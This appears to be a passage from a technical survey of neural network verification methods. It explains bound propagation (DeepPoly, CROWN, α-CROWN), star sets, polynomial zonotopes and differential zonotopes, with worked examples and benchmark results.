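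In the running example, symbolic propagation loses these relations early because both ReLUs in the first layer are unstable. It gives x7 = s5 + s6, with both symbols in [0, 2], so the upper bound on x7 is 4, the same as with boxes. It still proves the property, because the symbol for x10 cancels in x11 − x12, leaving s5 + s6 + 1, which lies in [1, 5].

Yang and colleagues prove that on fully connected ReLU networks with a box of inputs, boxes combined with symbolic propagation are more precise than zonotopes. However, their proof assumes a zonotope analysis that loses all relations at an unstable ReLU. DeepZ keeps some of them, which is why it bounds x7 by 3.

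The technique works best when most ReLUs are stable. For a single image on an MNIST network with 1,800 hidden neurons, the team counted the ReLUs that each method could show to be stable. When pixels could brighten by up to 0.1, the counts were 1,773 for symbolic propagation, 770 for zonotopes and 469 for boxes. At 0.6, they were 263, 200 and 177. The team also passed its bounds to the complete solver Reluplex, which reduced the total time for 25 queries from 32,992 to 5,076 seconds. The runs with and without these bounds gave contradictory results on one query.

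### Two linear bounds per neuron: DeepPoly

DeepPoly replaces the fresh symbol with a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on each neuron, both written in terms of earlier neurons. It also stores an interval [l, u] that contains every value these bounds allow. The bounds are exact for an affine neuron, where both are the neuron's own formula, and for a stable ReLU.

For an unstable ReLU with input x in [l, u] and output y, the bounds are

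λx ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with λ in [0, 1].

The upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above that line. The lower bound holds for any λ in the permitted range, because λx is at most 0 when x is negative and at most x when x is positive.

To choose λ, Singh and colleagues minimise the area between the two lines. This area consists of the triangle between ReLU and the upper line, plus two smaller triangles between ReLU and the lower line, one on each side of zero:

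area = ½(−lu + λl² + (1 − λ)u²).

The area is linear in λ, so it is always smallest at one of the two extremes. DeepPoly takes λ = 1 if u is greater than −l, and λ = 0 otherwise. The resulting area is never larger than −ul, the area of DeepZ's parallelogram. A zonotope cannot represent DeepPoly's triangle, because a zonotope's opposite sides are parallel.

With λ = 0 the output cannot fall below zero, which avoids the negative values that loosened DeepZ's bounds. With λ = 1 the output can fall as low as l, so DeepPoly has to record l as the lower end of the interval. A lower end of 0 would be correct for the network, but the analysis relies on the interval containing every value the linear bounds allow, and 0 would exclude the negative ones.

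Both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x are true, and keeping both would give the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU, a triangle with area −ul/2. The analysis keeps only one because the number of bounds could otherwise grow exponentially in the next layer. For example, if x5 ≥ 0, x5 ≥ x3, x6 ≥ 0 and x6 ≥ x4, then x7 = x5 + x6 has four lower bounds, namely 0, x3, x4 and x3 + x4. In general, a neuron with p positive weights on such ReLUs gets 2^p lower bounds, and one with q negative weights gets 2^q upper bounds. A neuron with 100 positive weights would have more lower bounds than any computer could store.

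### Back-substitution on the running example

Computing each neuron's interval directly from the intervals one layer earlier usually gives loose bounds, so DeepPoly uses back-substitution. It replaces the earlier neurons in a linear bound with their own linear bounds, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. To find a lower bound on an expression, it replaces each neuron with a positive coefficient by its lower bound and each neuron with a negative coefficient by its upper bound. For an upper bound, it does the opposite.

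In the running example, x3 and x4 both lie in [−2, 2]. Because u = −l, every λ gives the same area, and DeepPoly takes λ = 0:

0 ≤ x5 ≤ 0.5x3 + 1 and 0 ≤ x6 ≤ 0.5x4 + 1.

For x7 = x5 + x6, the lower bound is 0. The upper bound takes two substitutions:

x7 ≤ 0.5x3 + 0.5x4 + 2 = 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 2 = x1 + 2.

Since x1 is at most 1, x7 lies in [0, 3]. The intervals for x5 and x6 alone give [0, 4]. Back-substitution is tighter because x2 cancels when we write both neurons in terms of the inputs. The exact maximum of x7 is 2. The upper bound of 3 is looser because the upper lines lie above ReLU in the middle of the range. At the input (1, 0), x3, x4, x5 and x6 all equal 1, but each upper line has the value 1.5.

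Because x8 = x5 − x6 subtracts x6, its upper bound combines the upper bound of x5 with the lower bound of x6. This gives 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1, which is at most 2, and by the same reasoning the lower bound is −2. In the second ReLU layer, x7 is never negative, so x9 = x7 exactly. The other ReLU is unstable, with 0 ≤ x10 ≤ 0.5x8 + 1.

The upper bound on the first score now goes back through the whole network:

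x11 = x9 + x10 + 1
≤ x7 + 0.5x8 + 2
= 1.5x5 + 0.5x6 + 2
≤ 0.75x3 + 0.25x4 + 4
= x1 + 0.5x2 + 4
≤ 5.5.

If we had stopped at any earlier line and substituted the intervals of its neurons, we would have got 6. Singh and colleagues point out that an analyser can stop early to save time, or go all the way back to the input for only some neurons.

DeepPoly checks the property by adding an affine neuron for the difference of the scores, x9 + 1 = x5 + x6 + 1. The difference is at least 1 and at most x1 + 3, so it lies in [1, 4] and the property holds.

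| Quantity | Box | DeepZ | DeepPoly | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x7 | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | [1, 7] | [−0.25, 5.5] | [1, 5.5] | [1, 5] |
| x12 | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 − x12 | [−1, 7], or [1, 5] after folding | [0.25, 4] | [1, 4] | [1, 3] |

Back-substitution accounts for most of the running time. If a network has L layers of at most n neurons, an expression has at most n coefficients at a time. Moving it back through one affine layer means multiplying those coefficients by an n × n weight matrix, which takes about n² operations. Back-substitution for one neuron therefore takes O(n² · L) operations. The neurons of a layer don't depend on one another, so an analyser can process them all in parallel.

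### The same bounds as matrix products: CROWN

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN two months before the DeepPoly paper appeared. CROWN computes nearly the same bounds as DeepPoly. It starts at the output and works backwards, multiplying by each weight matrix in turn. At each activation layer, it also multiplies every coefficient by the slope of the upper or lower line, depending on the coefficient's sign. This produces a linear function Ax + c of the inputs that lies below the output everywhere in the region.

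The smallest value of that function has a closed form. If the region is a box with centre x0 in which every input may change by at most ε, the minimum is

Ax0 + c − ε(|A1| + … + |Am|),

where A1 to Am are the coefficients of the m inputs. Zhang and colleagues give similar formulas for regions that limit other measures of distance, such as the Euclidean length of the change.

The slopes depend on the interval [l, u] of each hidden neuron, so CROWN has to bound all the earlier layers first, treating each hidden neuron as an output. For a network with m layers of n neurons, this takes O(m²n³) time in total, which is DeepPoly's time per neuron summed over all neurons.

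For ReLU, CROWN uses the same upper line as DeepPoly and chooses the lower slope by the same area criterion. The two rules differ only when u = −l, where CROWN takes λ = 1. The earlier tool Fast-Lin instead gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). DeepZ also uses this slope, which explains why it and Fast-Lin were equally precise.

### Smooth activation functions

Back-substitution works for any activation function that we can enclose between two lines. The sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped, curving upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. Let g be such a function. DeepPoly uses two slopes, that of the chord between the ends of the curve and the smaller of the curve's slopes at those ends:

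λ = (g(u) − g(l))/(u − l) and λ′ = min(g′(l), g′(u)).

The lower line passes through the left end of the curve. Its slope is λ if the whole range is positive, because the curve then lies above its chord, and λ′ otherwise. The upper line passes through the right end, with slope λ if the whole range is negative or ends at zero, and λ′ otherwise. When the range contains both negative and positive values, both lines are the same as in DeepZ.

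For a positive range, CROWN's upper line may be the tangent at any point of the curve, and its lower line is the chord. For a negative range, the upper line is the chord and the lower line is a tangent. For a range that includes zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at some point d ≥ 0, which CROWN finds by binary search. If d lies beyond the right end of the range, u, CROWN uses the chord instead. The lower line is built the same way from the right end, with the directions reversed.

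The choice of lines matters a great deal for wide ranges. For tanh on [−1, 1], DeepPoly's lines have slope 0.42 and are 0.68 apart, while CROWN's have slope 0.82 and are 0.11 apart.

### What DeepPoly and CROWN could prove

In 2019, Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly much as they had tested DeepZ, using only images that the network classified correctly. The table shows the share of these images that each tool proved robust.

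| Network (hidden neurons) | Largest change per pixel | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (1,810) | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, fully connected (4,106) | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, sigmoid (3,010) | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST, tanh (3,010) | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected (7,178) | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |
| MNIST, convolutional (34,688) | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
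| MNIST, convolutional (34,688) | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (62,464) | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

On the fully connected networks, DeepPoly proved more and was up to seven times faster, partly because tighter bounds in early layers leave fewer unstable neurons in later ones. The paper reports the share of unstable neurons for two networks, and DeepPoly's share was smaller at every region size.

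The advantage was smaller on convolutional networks. DeepPoly took 88 seconds per image on the MNIST network at 0.3, compared with 17 for DeepZ, because zonotopes make better use of the many zero weights in convolutional layers. In the paper's results, DeepPoly was more precise than its competitors with a few exceptions, although the text says it always was. DeepZ was one percentage point ahead at 0.2 on the large MNIST network, and slightly ahead at smaller changes on another network. All the exceptions were on networks trained with DiffAI.

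Singh and colleagues also proved robustness to rotation for one image, a handwritten 3. Each pixel could first change by up to 0.001, and the image could then rotate by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. A single box around all the rotated images was far too large, so they divided the range of angles into 220 pieces of half a degree and each piece into 300 smaller ones. Interval arithmetic on the rotation program gave a box for each small piece, and the smallest box around each group of 300 became the input to one DeepPoly run. The proof failed without the finer division into 300, but with it all 220 runs succeeded, in about eight minutes in total.

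Zhang and colleagues instead searched for the largest pixel change at which the tool could still prove that the correct label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, using 100 random images. On an MNIST network with layers of 1,024 neurons, the average rose from 0.0082 with Fast-Lin to 0.0100 with CROWN, a gain of 21 percent. On a similar CIFAR-10 network the gain was 26 percent. CROWN took about twice as long, at 3.6 seconds for the MNIST network and 16.7 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network on one processor core. Since Fast-Lin is the special case of CROWN in which both lines have the same slope, the comparison isolates the benefit of choosing the lower slope separately.

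### Choosing slopes for the property: α-CROWN

The area rule is applied to each neuron separately, without regard to the property we want to prove. It happened to work in the running example because DeepPoly breaks the tie by choosing λ = 0. With a slightly larger input region, the proof fails.

Let x1 range over [−1, 1.1] instead of [−1, 1]. The property is still true, since x11 − x12 = x5 + x6 + 1 for all inputs. But x3 and x4 now lie in [−2, 2.1], so the area rule selects λ = 1 for both. The lower bound on x7 becomes x3 + x4 = 2x1, which can be −2, while its upper bound is about 3.2. The ReLU that produces x9 is therefore unstable, and the area rule selects λ = 1 there too. Back-substitution gives

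x11 − x12 = x9 + 1 ≥ x7 + 1 ≥ x3 + x4 + 1 = 2x1 + 1 ≥ −1,

and the proof fails. CROWN's rule gives the same −1 even on the original region, because it resolves the tie the other way.

Now leave the slopes open. Let a and b be the lower slopes for x5 and x6, and c the lower slope for x9. The same substitutions give

x11 − x12 ≥ 1 + c(ax3 + bx4) ≥ 1 − 2c · max(a, b).

With a = b = c = 1, the bound is −1. Its derivative with respect to c is −2, so lowering c raises it. At c = 0.4 the bound is 0.2, which proves the property, and at c = 0 it is 1, the exact minimum. The bound is sound for any values of the three slopes in [0, 1], so the search cannot produce a false proof, and the analyser can stop as soon as the bound is positive.

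A slope of 1 sometimes gives a tighter lower bound than a slope of 0. Suppose x lies in [−2, 1] and the output is max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x). The second ReLU is stable and equals 1 − x. The area rule takes λ = 0 for the first, so the lower bound on the output is 1 − x, which has a minimum of 0. With λ = 1 the lower bound is x + 1 − x = 1, the true minimum of the output. The better choice depends on what the rest of the network adds to the neuron's output.

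Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, turned this into a general method, now known as α-CROWN, where α stands for the vector of all the lower slopes. If L(x, α) is the linear lower bound that back-substitution produces, the method looks for

max over α of (min over x in X of L(x, α)), with every slope in [0, 1].

The inner minimum has the closed form given above, so a program can compute its gradient with respect to α and improve the slopes by gradient ascent. Each step takes a backward pass similar to those used in training a network, so the method is well suited to GPUs.

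Tuning also recovers much of the precision DeepPoly loses by keeping only one lower bound per neuron. A linear program can include both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, and for fixed intervals on the hidden neurons it gives the best bound these constraints allow. Xu and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Salman and colleagues that the slopes correspond to the variables of the dual linear program. With the same intervals, the best slopes therefore give the same bound as the linear program, without an exponential number of constraints. Tuning can also give a tighter bound than the linear program, because the slopes affect the intervals of the hidden neurons, which are fixed in the linear program. In the example, setting a = b = 0 would raise the lower bound on x7 to 0 and make the next ReLU stable.

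Xu and colleagues built these bounds into a complete verifier that splits unstable neurons into cases. On a few standard benchmarks, it was about 30 times faster than a basic version that used linear programming and up to three times faster than other recent complete verifiers. These speedups come from the whole verifier, including its batching of many cases on one GPU, so tuning the bounds accounts for only part of them.

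These bounds are still used in α,β-CROWN, which adds case splitting to α-CROWN and won VNN-COMP 2025. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) extends this verifier. According to the paper, existing implementations usually compute the hidden neurons' intervals once at the start, for example with α-CROWN, and then optimise only the final bound. Hidden neurons outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, so updating all their intervals for every case would take too long.

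### Products in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory from step to step. In a common type, the LSTM, gates control this memory by multiplying two neurons' activations, as in sigmoid(x) · tanh(y). A product depends on two inputs, so an analyser has to enclose a curved surface between two planes instead of a curve between two lines:

A1x + B1y + C1 ≤ sigmoid(x) · tanh(y) ≤ A2x + B2y + C2,

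for all x and y in their intervals. Once it has the planes, back-substitution works as before and goes back through the time steps to the inputs.

Prover, a 2021 tool by Ryou and colleagues, finds each plane by linear programming. It samples points on the surface and minimises their total vertical distance to the plane. The surface might cross the plane between samples, so Prover then checks for this and shifts the plane if necessary. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead minimises a weighted sum of the planes' tilt and the distance between them at the centre of the rectangle. That distance determines the volume between the planes, and the tilt is measured by how far their heights at the four corners differ from the height at the centre.

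Lin and colleagues argue that choosing both planes together helps, but solving for them separately would give the same result, because each term and constraint in their formula involves only one plane. Minimising the volume is also almost the same as minimising the average distance, as the paper observes for large numbers of samples. The new part of their method is therefore the penalty on tilt.

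Their tool, DeepPrism, verified many more cases than Prover on some tasks. For an LSTM with one layer of 32 hidden units that reads MNIST images in four steps, with pixel changes of up to 0.012, DeepPrism verified 83 percent of cases and Prover 45 percent. With seven steps, the figures were 53 and 14 percent. On a speech dataset with 35 commands, the two tools' results never differed by more than two percentage points.

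Both tools can also divide the rectangle into parts, compute a plane for each part and use a weighted average of the planes. They tune the weights by gradient descent for each rival label, much as α-CROWN tunes its slopes. After this step, the number of parts mattered more than the choice between Prover's planes and DeepPrism's, which made little difference. On a two-layer LSTM with pixel changes of up to 0.02, DeepPrism verified 18 percent of cases with two triangles and 64 percent with sixteen rectangles, which took about 2.7 times as long.

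## Star sets, polynomial zonotopes and sets for two runs

DeepPoly keeps only one of the two lower bounds on an unstable ReLU, and a zonotope cannot represent a triangle. Richer shapes avoid these losses but take more computation. A star set adds linear constraints to a zonotope's symbols, and a polynomial zonotope allows products of those symbols. Differential zonotopes are instead for properties that compare two runs of the same network.

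### Star sets

Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, define a star set by a centre c, basis vectors v1 to vm and a list of linear constraints on m variables:

{c + α1v1 + … + αmvm : Cα ≤ d}.

If the constraints only require each α to lie in [−1, 1], the star set is a zonotope. An affine layer turns c into Wc + b and each vi into Wvi, and the constraints stay the same. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a 2019 survey, points out that this is more efficient than applying the layer to a polyhedron stored as constraints on the neurons themselves.

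Star sets can also represent cuts exactly, which zonotopes cannot. To keep only the points where some neuron is at least zero, the analyser writes that neuron in terms of the α's and adds the condition to the list. An exact analysis of an unstable ReLU therefore cuts the star in two. It leaves the non-negative part unchanged. In the other part, it sets the neuron to zero by zeroing the neuron's entries in the centre and the basis vectors. Each unstable neuron can therefore double the number of stars.

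In the running example, the input square is the star with x1 = α1 and x2 = α2, both in [−1, 1]. Cutting at x3 = 0 and x4 = 0 gives four stars, which correspond to the four triangles of the exact solution. In the next layer x7 is never negative, and x8 takes both signs only in the right triangle, where it equals 2x2. The analysis ends with five stars, although four ReLUs could have produced 16. One of the five has the constraints 0 ≤ α2 ≤ α1 ≤ 1 and the outputs

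x11 = 1 + 2α1 + 2α2 and x12 = 2α2.

This is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (3, 0) and (5, 2), the exact reachable set. The other four stars cover only its edges or corners.

Because the α's still stand for the inputs, the exact analysis can also find every counterexample to a false property. Suppose the requirement were that x11 never exceeds 4. In the star above, points violate this when α1 + α2 > 1.5. The star for the top triangle gives the same condition, and no point in the remaining stars violates the requirement. The counterexamples are therefore exactly the inputs in the corner of the square where x1 + x2 > 1.5.

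### The approximate step

To avoid splitting, the analyser can replace the output of an unstable ReLU by a new variable. If the ReLU's input x lies in [l, u], the new variable β has three constraints:

β ≥ 0, β ≥ x and β ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Together they describe the full triangle around the graph of ReLU. Antal and colleagues give similar rules for other piecewise linear functions. For the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number γ instead of replacing them with zero, the first constraint becomes β ≥ γx and the upper line starts at γl instead of 0.

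For each neuron, the analyser finds the bounds l and u by linear programming, minimising and then maximising a linear expression in the variables subject to all the constraints collected so far. For a zonotope, computing these bounds takes only a sum of absolute values. If a layer has 1,000 unstable neurons, the approximate step adds 1,000 variables and 3,000 constraints, and each neuron in the next layer may then need two linear programs of that size. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, a 2020 paper that applies star sets to images, reduces the work by computing exact ranges only for pixels whose ReLU might be unstable.

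For the running example, let α3 and α4 stand for x5 and x6. The constraints on α3 are

α3 ≥ 0, α3 ≥ α1 + α2 and α3 ≤ 0.5(α1 + α2) + 1,

and those on α4 are the same with α1 − α2 in place of α1 + α2. Maximising α3 + α4 puts x7 in [0, 3], and the rest of the analysis also gives the same bounds as DeepPoly, with x11 − x12 in [1, 4].

The extra constraints help when x1 ranges up to 1.1, where DeepPoly's area rule fails. The star set uses both lower lines as constraints, so α3 and α4 cannot be negative, and the difference α3 + α4 + 1 is at least 1. α-CROWN gets the same bound without a linear programming solver.

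### Moving from approximate to exact analysis

Tools built on star sets usually try a fast analysis first and switch to a more precise one if that fails. Vanderbilt University's NNV, as its team describes it in Kaulen and colleagues, first runs the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it runs a relaxed approximate analysis, then a tighter one that uses zonotopes to filter the neurons beforehand, and finally the exact analysis if the network is small enough. It stops when one of these analyses proves the property or time runs out.

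nnenum, from Stony Brook University, also combines several levels of abstraction without giving up completeness. Its main method uses star sets, and its developers have added zonotopes and a preliminary form of DeepPoly-style bounds.

Both tools run their star-set analysis on CPUs, without the GPUs that speed up back-substitution. This may be one reason they came fifth and sixth of seven in VNN-COMP 2025.

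### Shapes between zonotopes and star sets

Zonotopes and star sets are both affine images of a simpler set, but they differ in which constraints they allow on the symbols. Several other shapes lie between them.

| Shape | Constraints on the symbols | How to find a neuron's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | Each symbol lies in [−1, 1] | Sum of absolute coefficients |
| Hexatope | Intervals, and limits on differences: εi − εj ≤ c | Minimum-cost flow |
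| Octatope | As for hexatopes, and limits on sums: ±(εi + εj) ≤ c | Minimum-cost flow with twice as many variables |
| Constrained zonotope | Each symbol lies in [−1, 1], and linear equations hold: Aε = b | Linear programming |
| Star set | Any linear inequalities: Cα ≤ d | Linear programming |

The goal in a minimum-cost flow problem is to send goods through a network of routes as cheaply as possible. It is a special kind of linear program with its own faster algorithms, so hexatopes and octatopes can add some constraints with less computation than a star set needs.

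The output triangle of the running example is a hexatope, since its only constraint linking two symbols is α2 − α1 ≤ 0. The cut at x3 = 0 requires α1 + α2 ≥ 0, which limits a sum, so it needs an octatope. These cuts can be represented exactly because the weights are all 1 or −1. In a trained network, the condition that a neuron is positive usually involves many symbols with different coefficients, so a hexatope or octatope can only approximate the cut.

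Constrained zonotopes have no such restriction and can represent any bounded polyhedron, because an extra symbol can turn an inequality into an equation. For the triangle, if α1 = 0.5 + 0.5ε1 and α2 = 0.5 + 0.5ε2, the inequality α2 ≤ α1 becomes the equation ε1 − ε2 − ε3 = 1, where ε3 is the extra symbol. So constrained zonotopes are as expressive as bounded star sets, but like star sets they need linear programming. PyRAT offers a related domain, which Lemesle and colleagues describe as zonotopes paired with inequality constraints.

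### Polynomial zonotopes

All the shapes so far are convex, meaning they contain the straight line between any two of their points. A network's reachable set often isn't convex. An exact star analysis represents such a set with many convex pieces, while a polynomial zonotope can itself be curved and non-convex.

In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022), Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues write each point of a polynomial zonotope as a centre plus two sums. In the first sum, each vector is multiplied by a product of powers of shared factors, such as α1³α2. In the second, as in an ordinary zonotope, each factor β multiplies only one vector. All the factors range over [−1, 1].

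A single input x = α in [−1, 1] is enough to show the effect. To enclose y = max(0, x), the method approximates it by a quadratic function and bounds the error. Kochdumper and colleagues give a formula that makes the quadratic zero and flat at x = l and equal to u at x = u. For this range, the result is

g(x) = 0.25(x + 1)².

The difference max(0, x) − g(x) always lies between −0.25 and 0, so the enclosure is

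x = α, y = 0.25α² + 0.5α + 0.125 + 0.125β.

This is a curved band of height 0.25. It contains the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1), which are both on the graph of ReLU, but not their midpoint (0, 0.5). Any convex enclosure has to contain that midpoint. The band has area 0.5, which is half the area of DeepZ's parallelogram and the same as the triangle's.

Affine layers are exact, as with zonotopes, but squaring an expression with h terms produces about h²/2 products, so the description grows with every quadratic layer and the analyser has to simplify it. Finding the exact range of a neuron takes too much computation, so Kochdumper and colleagues bound each term separately, using [0, 1] for products in which every exponent is even and [−1, 1] for the rest. In the example this gives y a range of [−0.5, 1], although the band only goes down to −0.25.

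A curved set doesn't help much when the only question is whether a linear function of the outputs stays below some limit, because the function has the same maximum over a set and its convex hull. On five queries about the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, Kochdumper and colleagues' method took between 0.16 and 0.43 seconds. It was the fastest tool on one query, but nnenum was two to six times faster on the other four. The curved shape matters more when the set goes on to a further nonlinear step, as it does when the network controls a physical system.

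### Networks that control a physical system

A neural network controller reads the state of a system, such as the position and speed of a car, at regular intervals and computes a control input that stays fixed until the next reading. To show that the car never gets too close to another, the analysis has to track both the network and the car through many such cycles.

Each cycle begins with a set that encloses the possible states. The analyser pushes this set through the network to enclose the possible control inputs, then combines the two sets to enclose every state the system can reach until the next reading. The set of states at the end starts the next cycle. Any unreachable states in that set go through the network again, so the error can grow from cycle to cycle.

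The precision of the analysis depends on how the analyser combines the states with the control inputs. Suppose a system has one state x in [−1, 1], the controller outputs u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. The true next state is 0.5x, so the range shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5]. If the analyser keeps only the intervals for x and u, it allows every combination of the two and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten cycles, the true range is about [−0.001, 0.001], but the analyser's range is about [−58, 58], so the analysis can't show that the controller is stable.

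Polynomial zonotopes avoid this because the states and control inputs share the same factors. A plain zonotope can also share factors and would handle this linear example exactly, but physical systems are rarely linear. A vehicle's sideways speed, for example, is its speed multiplied by the sine of its heading, so a small box of starting states can bend into a crescent. Exact star sets can follow such shapes through the network, but Kochdumper and colleagues explain that the number of stars grows rapidly over time. Earlier tools had to merge the stars into convex hulls or boxes, which often made the enclosures much larger.

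Kochdumper and colleagues report that in their closed-loop experiments, their method was significantly faster than the other tools on all but two benchmarks. For a four-state model of a car with a 500-neuron controller, the method took 3 seconds, compared with 93 for JuliaReach and 526 for Sherlock. They took the other tools' times from published papers instead of running everything on one machine, so small differences mean little. On one benchmark with a tanh controller, their method failed, while another tool, POLAR, succeeded in 3 seconds.

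### Results from ARCH-COMP 2026

A yearly comparison called ARCH-COMP provides more recent results, with all the tools run on the same hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 benchmarks, some of which contain several tasks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach bounds the controller with CROWN and follows the physical system with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the controller and Taylor models for the system. The fourth tool, immrax, combines CROWN with intervals or polyhedra.

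The table gives the time in seconds that three of the tools took to prove a selection of properties.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Keep an oscillating cart within limits (ReLU controller) | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | not proven | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Bring a quadrotor to a target height | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | not proven |
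| Navigate around an obstacle, standard controller | 411.6 | 134.9 | not proven |
| Navigate around an obstacle, robustly trained controller | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |

No shape was best on every problem. On the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting region into 1,024 parts and took about a hundred times as long as CORA. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting region a hundredth as wide in each direction. CORA failed on the double pendulum, while the other two tools succeeded by dividing the starting region, CROWN-Reach into 225 parts and JuliaReach into 72.

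The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and differ only in their training. The team trained one on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other.

immrax took a twenty-fifth of a second on each of two versions of the oscillating cart. But it assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of holding its output between readings, so its results are for slightly different systems. On the single pendulum it found a violation, while the other three tools proved the property for the original system.

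Two benchmarks remain difficult. In one, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. CORA solved it only after shrinking the starting region to 40 percent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3 percent of the volume. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that so many steps make the enclosures looser. In the other, a spacecraft must dock while obeying a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target, and no tool proved that it obeys the limit. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the limit being nonlinear. Loose enclosures also contribute, since CORA's reachable set grew out of control even though the simulated runs looked stable.

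These controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The list of solved tasks is nearly the same as in 2025. The main change was that JuliaReach became up to about three and a half times faster on several tasks after its developers reworked it.

### Polynomials fitted to the whole range

Many closed-loop tools approximate nonlinear functions by Taylor polynomials, which match a function and its derivatives at one point. These are accurate near that point but can be very inaccurate over a wide range. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) replaces them with Chebyshev polynomials, which match the function at points spread over the whole range. The rest of the polynomial zonotope analysis stays the same.

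The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)) shows why this matters. It is smooth for all real numbers, but if we allow complex ones, the denominator is zero at x = iπ and x = −iπ. A Taylor series converges only up to the nearest such point. A series centred at 0 therefore works only for inputs between about −3.14 and 3.14, and outside this range extra terms make it worse. Chebyshev polynomials converge on any interval that does not itself contain such a point. Xie and Alanwar compare the largest errors on [−4, 4]:

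| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.00000000006 |

They prove that for functions of this kind, no Taylor polynomial of high degree can meet a fixed error tolerance on a range that extends beyond the nearest such point. Chebyshev polynomials can meet the tolerance on a range of any width, but the required degree grows roughly in proportion to the width. The limit on Taylor polynomials is tighter for steeper sigmoids, such as those that switch a controller from one mode to another, and tightest when the range is centred on the switching point.

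Xie and Alanwar also identify cases where the change makes little or no difference. If the system's equations are polynomials, there is nothing to approximate, and the two methods gave identical results in 280 paired runs. For sines and exponentials, the Chebyshev version can cover a range at most twice as wide.

Xie and Alanwar report that, on closed loops, the new version proved some properties that the Taylor version could not. These proofs are for a discrete-time model, and covering the continuous system would also require bounding the error of each time step. The advantage over existing tools may be smaller than it appears in the table, because Kochdumper and colleagues had already fitted their quadratics to points sampled across the whole range and found that this usually worked better than Taylor expansion for sigmoid and tanh.

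### Sets for two runs

Proving local robustness for thousands of test images gives no guarantee for the next image the network receives. Global robustness covers all pairs of nearby inputs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define it with two numbers, ε and δ. For any two inputs x and x′ in the permitted range whose coordinates each differ by at most ε, a chosen output must satisfy |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.

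Analysing the two runs separately doesn't work, because it ignores how close their inputs are. In the running example, the margin between the two scores is x5 + x6 + 1, which ranges over [1, 3], so separate analyses can only show that the two runs' margins differ by at most 2. To get a tighter bound, the analyser also has to enclose the difference between the runs.

Write Δi for the difference between the two values of xi, and let the inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. Affine layers are easy because the biases cancel:

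Δ3 = Δ1 + Δ2 and Δ4 = Δ1 − Δ2, both in [−0.2, 0.2].

When two numbers pass through ReLU, the difference between them can shrink but never grow or change sign. So Δ5 lies between 0 and Δ3, and Δ6 between 0 and Δ4. A parallelogram around these possibilities gives

0.5Δ3 − 0.1 ≤ Δ5 ≤ 0.5Δ3 + 0.1,

and the same bounds hold for Δ6 with Δ4 in place of Δ3. Adding the upper bounds gives Δ5 + Δ6 ≤ Δ1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3, and the lower bound is −0.3 by symmetry. The margin can therefore change by at most 0.3 between any two such inputs anywhere in the square. The true maximum is 0.2.

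Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, carry three zonotopes through the network, one for each run and one for the difference between them. All three share noise symbols, so information about each run can tighten the bounds on the difference. For example, if a ReLU is inactive in both runs, the difference after it is zero. The technique builds on an earlier tool, VeryDiff, which compares two networks on the same input.

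Requiring a classifier to give the same label to every pair of nearby inputs is too strict, because inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between labels can be arbitrarily close together. An earlier definition therefore required matching labels only when the network was confident about one of the two inputs, measuring confidence by the probability the network assigns to its chosen label. Athavale and colleagues found in experiments that even networks that seemed secure could fail this test. Their version requires matching labels only when the network is confident about both inputs. It allows a small change to turn a confident answer into an unconfident wrong one, which is acceptable if a person checks the unconfident answers.

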